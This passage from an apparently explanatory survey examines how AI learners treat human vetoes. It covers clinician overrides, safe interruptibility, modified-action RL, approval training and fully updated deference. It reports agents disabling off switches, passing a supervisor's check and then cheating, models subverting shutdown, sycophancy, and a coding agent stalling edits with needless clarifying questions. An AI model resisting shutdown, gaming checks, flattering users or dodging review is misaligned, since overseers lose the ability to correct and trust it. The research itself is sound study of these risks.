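*R* is the value of an action for this patient under this payment arrangement. κ is the clinician's capability, a number between 0 and 1 that can differ between areas of medicine and change over time. β₀ and β₁ are positive constants, so even the least capable clinician has some influence. When the program updates its reward model, it gives more weight to choices by clinicians with a high κ.

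The weighting is meant to prevent *suppression bias*, in which a program stops making correct but difficult recommendations because many people vetoed them for lack of skill or confidence. Singh and colleagues imagine 50 clinicians who treat heart failure. Experienced internists override the recommendation to start the drug 15% of the time, mid-career nurse practitioners 55% and early-career nurse practitioners 80%. The pooled rate is 55%. In an unweighted Bradley–Terry model, that rate puts the drug about 0.2 points below the alternative, so the program would stop recommending it. The internists' choices alone would put the drug about 1.7 points above the alternative.

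Singh and colleagues read the internists' 15% override rate as evidence about the drug and the rise from 15% to 80% as evidence about missing skills. On that reading, the program should keep recommending the drug and give less experienced clinicians more help, such as the relevant test results, a dosing schedule and a reminder of when to repeat the blood tests. These override rates are illustrative, not measured. Singh and colleagues wrote that validation of the framework's predictions was under way and that they would report it separately.

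How well the correction works depends on how strong it is. In a second illustration, 35 of the 50 clinicians override the drug because they lack skill, and the 15 skilled ones accept it. The drug comes out ahead only if each skilled clinician's choice affects the scores more than 35/15, or about 2.3, times as much as each unskilled clinician's. Singh and colleagues don't give values for β₀ and β₁, so the framework doesn't guarantee this. A very strong weighting risks what they call amplification bias. If the skilled clinicians all trained in the same region and share a bad habit, the program will pick up the habit faster than it would without weights.

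The early-career group's 80% override rate is also hard to explain with the formula. A low κ brings a clinician's choices closer to a coin toss, so if the drug really is the better option, the formula gives every clinician at least a 50% chance of accepting it. The early-career group accepts it only 20% of the time. Their lack of skill biases them toward rejecting the drug, and the formula has no term for that bias. Giving these overrides less weight limits the damage but doesn't explain them. Freedman and colleagues' example of the shopper describes them better. Starting the drug was never really among the nurse practitioner's options, so his referral shows little about which option is better.

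Unreliable judgements skew in one direction in other settings too. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), people who rated the harmfulness of prompts inconsistently also tended to see less harm in them. Excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts, but it is unknown whether this would produce a better reward model.

### How a skilled dissenter can look incompetent

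The program has no direct measure of κ. Singh and colleagues estimate it by alternating between two steps:

1. Hold the reward model fixed and check how well it predicts each clinician's decisions in each area of medicine. Clinicians whose decisions it predicts well get a high κ, and the others get a low one.
2. Hold the κ values fixed and retrain the reward model, giving more weight to clinicians with a high κ.

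The program then repeats both steps with the new model. The approach has a long history in medicine. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), Dawid and Skene proposed a method in 1979 for estimating patients' true responses from recorded answers that might contain errors. Their method assumes that different people's errors are independent once the truth is fixed. Researchers who use it usually also assume that people do better than chance, either individually or on average, according to *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014).

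Suppression bias breaks both assumptions. Suppose the program starts by giving the 50 clinicians equal weight. Because 35 of them chose referral, the first reward model scores referral higher. The program then grades the clinicians by how well this model predicts their choices. The 35 who lacked the skill get high grades, while the 15 experts get low grades and have less influence in the next round. The procedure worsens the bias it was supposed to remove because it marks the experts down for the disagreement that made their choices useful.

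The starting point is therefore crucial. Singh and colleagues suggest that for the first four to eight weeks the program should take its recommendations from medical guidelines and weight all overrides equally. Meanwhile it should form rough estimates of capability from credentials, experience and specialist training. These estimates will help if those are good guides to skill. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, raters' demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or none of the variation in their consistency. Years of treating heart failure are probably a better guide to whether someone can safely start a heart drug, but that needs checking.

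The method can identify a lone expert under some conditions. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, trained language models on answers from three simulated annotators, one of whom was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%. Their method estimated each annotator's reliability without using any correct answers. On three sets of questions with four or five options, it rated the good annotator between 0.84 and 0.96 and the poor ones no higher than 0.26. It also worked with real annotators of very uneven quality who labelled Wikipedia comments for personal attacks, raising accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4% when each comment had only one label.

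A plain veto offers only two options, and the method's estimates were much worse on a set of two-option questions, where it rated the good annotator at just 0.28. Yet the largest language model reached 76% accuracy, compared with 26% after ordinary training. This is surprising because two of the three annotators picked the wrong answer 90% of the time, so the answers alone would have favoured the wrong side. The language model had probably already learned enough about the subject to identify the reliable annotator. The guidelines could provide that prior knowledge in Singh and colleagues' system, but a doctor who is right to depart from an outdated guideline would then look incompetent from the start.

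A low score can have other innocent causes. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), most of the annotators with extremely low reliability scores had labelled too few examples for a stable estimate. People can also be expert in different things. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example where Dawid and Skene's method does worse than a majority vote because there are two groups of workers, each expert on one type of item and ignorant of the other. Singh and colleagues partly avoid this problem by estimating capability separately for each area of medicine, but an area such as heart failure may still be too broad.

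### Is the person wrong, or the model?

Robotics researchers have drawn a very different conclusion from the same measurement. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who keeps pushing a robot arm down because cups should stay close to the table. The robot's model has no term for distance from the table, so no goal it can represent explains the pushes. The method estimates a low β, as it would for a clumsy person, but Bobu and colleagues interpret the low value as a sign that the model is missing something. The robot should then learn less from the pushes, and its designers should look for the missing consideration.

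In medicine, this would mean that a clinician whose decisions the program predicts badly deserves a closer look before the program discounts their vetoes. Singh and colleagues partly allow for this, since their "context" category covers information missing from the chart. But their program classifies an override as a capability override partly because clinicians with a high κ accept the recommendation that this clinician rejects. The program's estimates of the override's cause, the clinician's capability and the reward model therefore depend on one another. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that these estimates settle on an answer, let alone the right one.

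More data of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that any pattern of behaviour is compatible with any set of values, given a suitable account of how the person turns values into actions. The 35 overrides are equally consistent with clinicians who favour the drug but can't start it safely, skilled clinicians who think referral is better, and even clinicians who want to harm their patients but are bad at it. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because reversing both a person's values and their way of pursuing them gives an explanation of about the same complexity. Some assumption about how people reason or what they want has to come from outside the record.

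Agreement is also a poor test of competence when a question has no single right answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes people who extend the designers' judgement, people who supply evidence, and people who have the authority to decide. Agreement among them is a reasonable check when they are applying the designers' standard or reporting facts, but not when they represent a population with varied views or when the decision is theirs to make. Whether a drug keeps people out of hospital is a question of fact, but whether to accept its side effects is up to the patient. A clinician who vetoes the drug on a patient's behalf is no less competent because other clinicians' patients accepted it.

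### Patient outcomes as an anchor

Singh and colleagues recognize that a reward model trained in this way could reflect the clinicians' shared biases instead of the patients' interests. To check for this, they test the trained model on unseen cases with known patient outcomes, which don't depend on anyone's opinion. If the actions it scores higher are associated with worse outcomes, they reject the model and start again with stronger initial assumptions about who is capable. They don't use outcomes in training, so that the test remains independent of the choices it is meant to check.

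In principle, this test could vindicate a skilled dissenter. If the 15 experts' patients stay out of hospital and the referred patients don't, a model that prefers referral should fail. But clinicians may refer sicker patients, who would have gone to hospital more often whatever anyone prescribed. Singh and colleagues say that the test needs statistical methods for separating the effect of a treatment from the reasons for choosing it, and that without them it would yield confident but biased results. Those methods can adjust only for recorded differences, and a clinician's reason for a veto is often missing from the chart.

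Some outcomes never reach the program, because patients change insurers or get treatment elsewhere, and because records capture deaths and hospital stays much better than a slow decline at home. Failing the test also doesn't show what went wrong. If the initial assumptions about capability were the problem, starting again with stronger ones will make the problem worse.

The test also applies to the model as a whole, so it could easily miss a dissenter who is right about a small group of patients. Checking each clinician's overrides separately would be more direct but needs many patients. Detecting a fall in hospitalizations from 20% to 10% by the usual statistical standards requires about 200 patients in each group. In Singh and colleagues' examples, a clinician looks after about 200 patients in total, and many would never face the decision in question.

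## The veto as obstacle: learners that adapt to being overridden

The methods described so far use vetoes to find out what people want. A program that simply learns to raise its score may instead treat vetoes as an obstacle. This can happen even if its designers never set a penalty for vetoes, as long as a blocked action earns nothing.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of bringing boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. Outdoor work therefore yields only 0.5 on average, so a robot that learns from its average reward will stay indoors. The robot learns the wrong priorities even though the designers set the rewards correctly and the person was right to step in.

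In the same way, a program that maximizes reward may avoid a human reviewer. Suppose it can choose between a reviewed option and an unreviewed one. The reviewed option gives a reward of 10, but the reviewer blocks it 60% of the time, and then it gives nothing. The unreviewed option always gives 6. The reviewed option's average reward is 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the program chooses the unreviewed one. It would do so whenever the reviewer blocked more than 40% of proposals. A program that ignores the blocking compares 10 with 6 and keeps proposing the reviewed option, although its average reward is only 4.

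How a company logs blocked proposals can determine which of these programs it ends up with. When the reviewer blocks a proposal, the program does nothing and earns zero. If the log credits that zero to the proposal, the reviewed option's average falls to 4. If the log credits it to doing nothing, the average for reviewed proposals that went ahead stays at 10. An engineer choosing between the two methods may not realize that the choice determines whether the program learns to avoid review.

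The harm from this avoidance depends on why the reviewer blocks proposals. If the blocked proposals were sound, the program gives up an option worth 10 for one worth 6. If they were harmful, the program is right to drop them, but it moves to work that nobody checks, and the figure of 6 may leave out similar harms there.

### Modified-action decision processes

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out which learning methods adapt to overrides and which ignore them. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). The model has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of reaching each state after each action, a reward R(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy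 π gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

In the standard model, the learner always carries out the action it chose. Langlois and Everitt's *modified-action Markov decision process* drops this assumption by adding one more element,

P_A(*a* | π, *s*),

which is the probability that action *a* actually happens in state *s* when the learner's policy is π. If nobody interferes, this equals π(*a* | *s*). In the example above, if the policy always proposes the reviewed option, P_A gives that option 40% and doing nothing 60%.

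P_A can depend on the whole policy as well as the current choice, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects a program before deciding whether to let it run. It covers unwanted interference too, such as a worn motor that makes a robot's arm move the wrong way.

### Which learners ignore overrides

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the usual objectives of reinforcement learning all lead to an optimal policy. Langlois and Everitt proved that these objectives lead to different policies when someone modifies the agent's actions.

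The simplest objective is total reward. Evolution strategies maximize it directly by trying many variants of a policy and moving towards those that score well. The scores include the effects of every override, so the learner adapts to overrides.

Other methods estimate an action value Q(*s*, *a*), the total discounted reward to expect from carrying out *a* in state *s* and then continuing. Q-learning looks for values that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

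Q(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) + γ × E[max Q(*s*′, *a*′)],

where *s*′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. P_A doesn't appear anywhere in this equation. Q-learning values each action as if the learner could always take the best action next, so it arrives at the policy that would be best if nobody ever interfered.

Sarsa replaces the maximum in Q-learning's update with the value of the next action under the learner's current policy. Overrides make "the next action" ambiguous. Virtual Sarsa uses the action the policy would choose, and it ends up with the same values as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that actually happens, so it accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one.

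Two versions of the example show the difference. In the one-step version, the program picks an option and the reviewer may block it immediately. In the two-step version, the program first picks a work queue, and the reviewer may then block what it proposes there. The table does not include discounting.

| Learner | One-step version | Two-step version |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reward maximization | 4 against 6: unreviewed | 4 against 6: unreviewed |
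| Q-learning | 10 against 6: reviewed | 10 against 6: reviewed |
| Virtual Sarsa | 10 against 6: reviewed | 10 against 6: reviewed |
| Empirical Sarsa | 10 against 6: reviewed | 4 against 6: unreviewed |

Langlois and Everitt proved these results only for learners that store a separate value for every combination of state and action, which large neural networks don't do. The learner must also carry out every action in every state an unlimited number of times. If a reviewer always blocks an action, the learner never observes what it yields, and the estimate for that action stays at its initial value. For Empirical Sarsa, a solution may not exist.

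### Two adversarial incentives

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways in which a learner can adapt to overrides. A learning method has an *adversarial state incentive* if it favours policies that lead to situations where overrides restrict it less, as in the move to the unreviewed queue. It has an *adversarial policy incentive* if it favours policies less likely to trigger an override in the current situation. Direct reward maximization has both incentives, Empirical Sarsa has only the state incentive, and Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa have neither.

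Here "adversarial" means only that the learner gains reward by adjusting to the reviewer's rule for overriding, so a different rule would have produced a different policy. The program need not have any hostile intention, or even any representation of the reviewer.

Langlois and Everitt tested the four methods in very small simulated worlds. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned to leave the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy learned to disable it.

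In another, the agent could get a small reward by moving onto a bottle of whisky, but a random move then replaced its chosen move 90% of the time. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did badly because they drank the whisky, while the other two avoided it. The model treats drunkenness and supervision alike because both replace the chosen action with a different one. A learner that ignores its supervisor will therefore also ignore damage to itself, unless the designers record the two differently.

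In a third test, a flaw in the reward gave the agent one more point for cheating on a task than for doing it properly. The agent could work in a simulation or, for two extra points, in reality. A supervisor checked the agent's behaviour in simulation and, if the agent cheated in the check, aborted the real task at a score of −3. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task but cheated in the check, so the supervisor kept stopping them and they scored close to −3. Empirical Sarsa learned to choose the simulation and cheat there, for about 1 point. The evolution strategy needed far more training but scored highest, by learning to pass the check and then cheat in reality. For each method, all 100 training runs produced the same policy.

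Langlois and Everitt say the lowest-scoring agents were arguably the best to have, because their failures made the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. An engineer who compared only the scores would have picked the evolution strategy.

### Safe interruptibility and its price

The idea of a learner that ignores overrides goes back to Orseau and Armstrong. They call a learner *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't bias what it eventually learns. However often people have interrupted it, it should come to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's policy instead of as an event in the outside world. They proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not, and fixed Sarsa with the same substitution that Virtual Sarsa makes. They also proved that an idealized agent that can learn any deterministic environment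 a computer could simulate has a weaker version of the property.

Ignoring overrides has a practical advantage when supervision will end after training. Suppose a supervisor keeps a self-driving car from leaving the road while it learns. A car that adapts to this help may come to rely on it, whereas one that ignores it has to learn to stay on the road by itself.

But the proof requires that the interruption button sometimes fail during training, so that the learner can try everything often enough. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, a press may fail with probability 1/√*n* on the learner's *n*th visit to a state. That is 10% on the hundredth visit and 1% on the ten-thousandth. Orseau and Armstrong allow lower failure rates that shrink at the same speed, and they leave open whether the rate could fall faster. Safe interruptibility is thus a property of what the machine learns, and it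 doesn't guarantee that every veto takes effect. (Designs that make the veto binding are a separate matter.)

A learner that ignores overrides also learns nothing from them. The program in the example will propose the reviewed option indefinitely, and the reviewer will have to keep blocking 60% of its proposals. This does little harm if the designers have specified the reward correctly, as Orseau and Armstrong assume. Rain doesn't affect how useful it is to fetch boxes, so the robot shouldn't learn anything about boxes from being carried inside when it rains.

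However, reviewers often block proposals because the reward doesn't account for something that matters. Suppose each blocked proposal would have been worth −20 because of the harm it caused. Without the reviewer, the option would be worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8 on average, but the program still values it at 10. The reviewer prevents the harm while she is there, but her vetoes do not correct the program.

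### Vetoes and settled goals

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, makes a more general argument that a standing veto is a cost to an agent whatever its goal, provided that the goal is settled and doesn't itself require people to exist and do well. The goal must also take time to achieve and depend on the agent continuing to operate. Let *X*\* be the agent's expected success if nobody ever used the veto, *v* the probability that somebody uses it, and *L* the average loss when they do. Expected success is then

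*X*\* − *v* × *L*.

If *X*\* is 100, *L* is 50 and *v* is 10%, expected success is 95. If *v* rises to 20%, expected success falls to 90. The calculation doesn't depend on the goal, so a program that designs bridges and one that sorts mail face the same kind of loss.

Clark calls the result "nearly analytic", meaning that it follows almost directly from its assumptions, so the assumptions matter most. One is that *L* stays the same as *v* changes. If people veto more often but over smaller matters, so that *v* is 20% and *L* only 20, expected success is 96, higher than before. The result also assumes that the resources people supply stay the same, because an agent that depends on people for electricity and hardware can't be compared with one that has no people around.

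The most important assumption is that the agent's goal is "settled". In Clark's sense, a goal is settled only if the agent expects vetoes neither to reveal anything useful about the goal nor to catch mistakes the agent would otherwise make. If the agent does expect useful correction, it loses less from vetoes and can even benefit from them. In the off-switch game, for example, the robot learns about the goal from the veto. An agent that is certain of its goal can also benefit if it sometimes makes mistakes in pursuing it.

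Suppose a needless veto blocks an action worth 10 points, while a justified one prevents a mistake that would lose 40. Vetoes then raise the agent's expected success if more than one in five is justified. The agent's incentive depends on its estimate of that share, so an overconfident agent could treat helpful vetoes as a pure loss.

Having an incentive in this sense also doesn't mean that an agent will act on it. Clark's argument is about agents that maximize expected success, and Langlois and Everitt showed that many learners don't do this when people modify their actions. Q-learning, for example, doesn't learn to avoid overrides, even though it has a fixed reward and gives overrides no credit. The loss from being overridden changes a program's behaviour only if it appears in the training signal and the training method responds to it.

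### Training on approval

Developers often train language models with *policy gradient* methods, which let the model vary its output and then make high-scoring outputs more likely. There is little theory about how these methods respond to overrides. Orseau and Armstrong left the wider family of policy-search methods as an open question. Langlois and Everitt tested one policy gradient method in a setting where actions the policy favoured were less likely to happen, but left a precise account of its behaviour to future work. The method scored −0.54, compared with −0.46 for Q-learning and 0.55 for an evolution strategy. Products that companies have trained on people's approval provide better evidence.

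Cursor, which makes a code editor, gave its Tab program an explicit penalty for rejected suggestions. Tab suggests a programmer's next change, and the programmer accepts by pressing a key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of the reward, with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. With these values, the threshold rule that Horvitz used for LookOut implies that Tab should make a suggestion only if the probability of acceptance exceeds 25%.

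The new program made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected over a fifth fewer. That is an improvement, because unwanted suggestions interrupt people's work. But this kind of reward doesn't distinguish bad suggestions from good ones that programmers tend to reject, so it could also produce suppression bias.

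A program can also raise its acceptance rate by proposing things that nobody would bother to refuse. GitHub originally optimized its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company realized this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it added other measures, including how many accepted characters remain in the finished code. A newer model raised the number of retained characters by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. Keeping code is better evidence of its quality than accepting it, although programmers also keep code with faults they haven't noticed.

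Cursor later trained Composer, a program that carries out longer coding tasks, on users' responses, releasing a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reported that Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. But at one point Composer had learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Asking is sensible when a request is unclear, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed. The share of responses containing edits fell until the engineers noticed and changed the reward. An increase in deference can therefore be a sign of a flaw in the reward.

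### Better work or better appearance

People may approve of a long written answer that only looks right, because they can't test it the way a programmer can run code. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) reported evidence of this. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about stories and its solutions to programming problems. Training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made the model better at convincing these judges but no better at the tasks.

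*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious faults in the experiment. The training program had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model that scored the answers didn't receive the story, so it could reward persuasive arguments without being able to tell whether they were correct.

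Chandna and colleagues restored the stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. In the original experiment, accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50% during training, but in the corrected version it rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They repeated only one of the experiment's settings and didn't rerun the tests with human judges, so the question remains open. Still, the comparison suggests training on approval can improve the work if the approver has enough information to recognize good work.

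Training can also raise approval while reducing honesty. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On questions meant to test political neutrality, the same training increased weasel words by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by about 6.1%. Unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) each rose by about 4%.

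Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Their experiment was about feedback from paid annotators, which they distinguish from feedback from a product's users. They say user feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in practice. Vetoes in everyday work are closer to user feedback, because they come from people who are busy with something else and may not check each answer carefully.

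In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is a mild veto, and OpenAI noted that it usually means something went wrong. But the company believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. According to the news report *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had thought before the release that the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users rated it favourably. Those ratings were a poor check on the update because the company had trained the model on much the same kind of approval.

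## Whether a machine that has learned from vetoes still has reason to accept them

Training on approval can produce a program that pleases its reviewers without serving them. But even a program that learns exactly what its designers intended, treating each veto as evidence about what people want, may stop accepting vetoes because of what it has learned. The robot in the off-switch game waits for the person's answer because the person has information it lacks, and the more it learns, the less the next answer can add.

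This question is called the problem of fully updated deference. A machine is fully updated when it has taken account of all the evidence it can usefully gather. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, set out the problem in an article on the website Arbital. The article criticized the approach behind the off-switch game, an approach that Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley, favours.

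### From learning to resistance

The argument has four steps:

1. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to defer to them, as long as their behaviour is evidence about what they want.
2. The machine can collect this evidence by watching people and asking them questions, without giving them the final say.
3. Once it has collected all the evidence worth having, it gains nothing by waiting for their decision.
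4. A machine that can foresee this has a reason to resist being switched off now, so that it can finish learning and then act.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the last step with a deliberately silly example. Designers build a machine to maximize whatever people want, and it arrives at three theories: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. This is good evidence against blue paperclips, but it doesn't show which of the other two theories is right.

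If complete success scores 1 and making the wrong thing scores 0, guessing between the two theories has an expected score of 0.5, and so does making half of each. If people left to themselves would score 0.6 by whichever theory is true, allowing the shutdown is better than guessing, which is why Russell's group expects such a machine to defer. But the machine could also refuse to shut down, find out which theory is right and act on it, for a score close to 1. This is the best option if finding out lowers the score by less than 0.4.

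The people in the example want neither paperclips nor staples. They could resolve the machine's uncertainty by naming a colour, but that wouldn't help them, because every theory it considers is wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated part of the problem in the original paper on the off-switch game. They acknowledged that in their model the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had other sources, it might have a reason to disable the switch, learn from them and then decide for itself.

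Designers can't keep a machine deferring to people by giving it a question it can never answer. *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a post on an online forum, distinguishes how uncertain an agent is from how much it expects to learn. Suppose the hotel assistant thinks a booking is equally likely to be worth 60 or −40 to Alice, and that nothing she says or does will ever reveal which. The average is 10, so it books the hotel. It remains completely unsure which value is right, but it has no reason to ask. The assistant therefore has a reason to defer only if Alice's behaviour is informative, and in that case it can learn from her behaviour until it no longer needs her answers.

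Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models given several tasks were warned that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over what a user writes. The experiment doesn't test the argument from fully updated deference, because a model that has simply learned to finish tasks could behave this way without estimating what people want or how much it has left to learn.

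### The hotel after a year of learning

The hotel example shows how quickly the reason to ask can shrink. At first the booking's utility to Alice could be from −40 to 60, and asking her is worthwhile as long as she gives the wrong answer less than about 31% of the time. Suppose the assistant watches her choose hotels for a year and narrows the range to between −5 and 45, with every value equally likely.

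The average is now 20. There is a 10% chance that she would dislike the hotel, and in those cases the average utility is −2.5. A perfectly reliable answer would therefore save her only 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking is worth

20.25 − 20.5*e*,

which is more than 20 only if *e* is below 0.25/20.5, or about 1.2%.

For any range from −*a* to *b* in which every value is equally likely and *b* is larger than *a*, the highest error rate at which asking pays is

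*a*² / (*a*² + *b*²).

Because the formula squares both numbers, the limit falls steeply as the assistant rules out bad outcomes.

| Range of utilities | Value of booking at once | Value of asking if Alice never errs | Gain from asking | Highest error rate at which asking pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 31% |
| −15 to 35 | 10 | 12.25 | 2.25 | 16% |
| −5 to 45 | 20 | 20.25 | 0.25 | 1.2% |
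| 5 to 55 | 30 | 30 | 0 | None |

If Alice errs 5% of the time both before and after the year of learning, asking her was originally worth 16.7, compared with 10 for booking at once. After the year, asking is worth about 19.2 and booking at once is worth 20, so her veto no longer has value to the assistant.

The exact numbers depend on what the assistant learns, but on average, learning reduces the benefit of asking Alice. Before it learns anything, the assistant can expect 18 by asking a perfectly reliable Alice and 10 by deciding alone. Learning can't raise the 18 on average, because Alice already makes the right choice every time, but it can raise the 10. An assistant that knew exactly what each hotel was worth to her would book only the 60% she would like, for an average of 18 without asking.

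Learning can also leave the assistant nearly undecided. If it finds that the utility lies between −10 and 10, asking Alice helps at any error rate below 50%. But even a perfect answer adds only 2.5 on average, so asking isn't worthwhile if the time and annoyance lower Alice's utility by 3.

### When the person knows something else

In the hotel example, the only thing Alice knows that the assistant doesn't is her own taste. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an off switch could be useful even if a robot knew a person's utility function exactly, because the person might know a fact about the world that the robot doesn't and so see that its plan would be disastrous.

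*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models such differences in knowledge. The payoff depends on the state of the world, and the person and the machine each observe something about that state. The moves are the same as in the original game. The two players share the same payoff, the person is perfectly rational, waiting does not reduce the payoff, and the game lasts one round. Garber and colleagues looked for the best pair of policies, one for the person and one for the machine.

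"The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game" calls the person's observation *redundant* if it reveals nothing about the state beyond what the machine's observation reveals. The paper proves that there is then a best pair of policies in which the machine never waits. If instead the machine's observation is redundant, there is a best pair in which it always waits. The original off-switch game is an example of this second case, because the person knows her own preferences and the machine knows nothing that she doesn't.

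As a machine learns from vetoes, they give it less information and become more of an obstacle. Once it knows everything the person's answer could reveal, the answer is redundant. The answer is also redundant if, before the machine acts, the person can tell it everything she has observed. Waiting for her answer may still do as well as acting, but only if the delay does no harm and she makes no mistakes.

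Often neither side knows everything. In Garber and colleagues' example, a person wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. Her assistant has obtained some code that is either legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which type it has. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

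| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. On version 1.0, running code of an unknown type is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she lets it run. The two versions are equally likely, so the expected payoff is 1.

Suppose instead the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits for her decision only when the code is modern. When it waits, she can infer that the code is modern, and she allows it only on version 2.0. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So the assistant serves her better by sometimes bypassing her, even though she is perfectly rational and it has no goal of its own.

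Giving the person more information might seem like a good way to restore the machine's reason to wait, but it can do the opposite. Garber and colleagues show this with three equally likely versions and two types of code:

| Her system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, she stops the code on both 1.0 and 1.1. With type A code, this prevents a loss of 2 and gives up a gain of 1, so the assistant does best to wait. If she can see the full number, she stops the code on 1.0 and allows it on 1.1. With type A code, this gives up the gain and accepts the loss, so the assistant does best to run it without asking. Seeing the full number therefore raises the expected payoff from 1 to 4/3 but gives her fewer chances to veto.

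A more promising remedy is for the machine to share what it knows. In the first example, if the assistant could tell her which type of code it had, she would make the right choice every time. The expected payoff would be 2, and the assistant could always wait. But this works reliably only if the machine can report everything it has observed. Garber and colleagues proved that when a machine can send only a limited number of different messages, allowing one more message can switch it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

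They don't know how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. They also accept that the machine in these games acts alone only when doing so raises the payoff it shares with the person. The loss of deference is worrying if that payoff leaves out something the person cares about, and they think a formal payoff often will.

### Useful disobedience

Milli and colleagues study what happens to deference over many rounds. In each round a person orders one of several actions, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. They define *obedience* as the probability that the robot follows the order, and the *autonomy advantage* as the expected reward of the robot's choice minus that of the order. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so it can't do better than the person's decisions.

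The proof that a robot can do better by inferring what people want also shows that, with a correct model, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that obeys every order. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. If she gives the best order 80% of the time, the share of orders it obeys approaches 80%. If each of her other orders would lose her 5 points, the robot's disobedience eventually gains her an average of 1 point per order. People who make more mistakes benefit more in the end, although the robot takes longer to learn what they want because their orders are noisier evidence.

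So a robot with a correct model becomes less obedient only by refusing mistaken orders, but one with an incorrect model also refuses good ones. Suppose the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, so it rejects a further 15% of all her orders, each of which would have been 10 points better than what it does instead. These refusals lose an average of 1.5 points per order, more than the 1 point the robot gains by correcting her mistakes, so she would be better off with a robot that always obeyed. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots whose models left out something the person cared about sometimes did worse than obedient ones.

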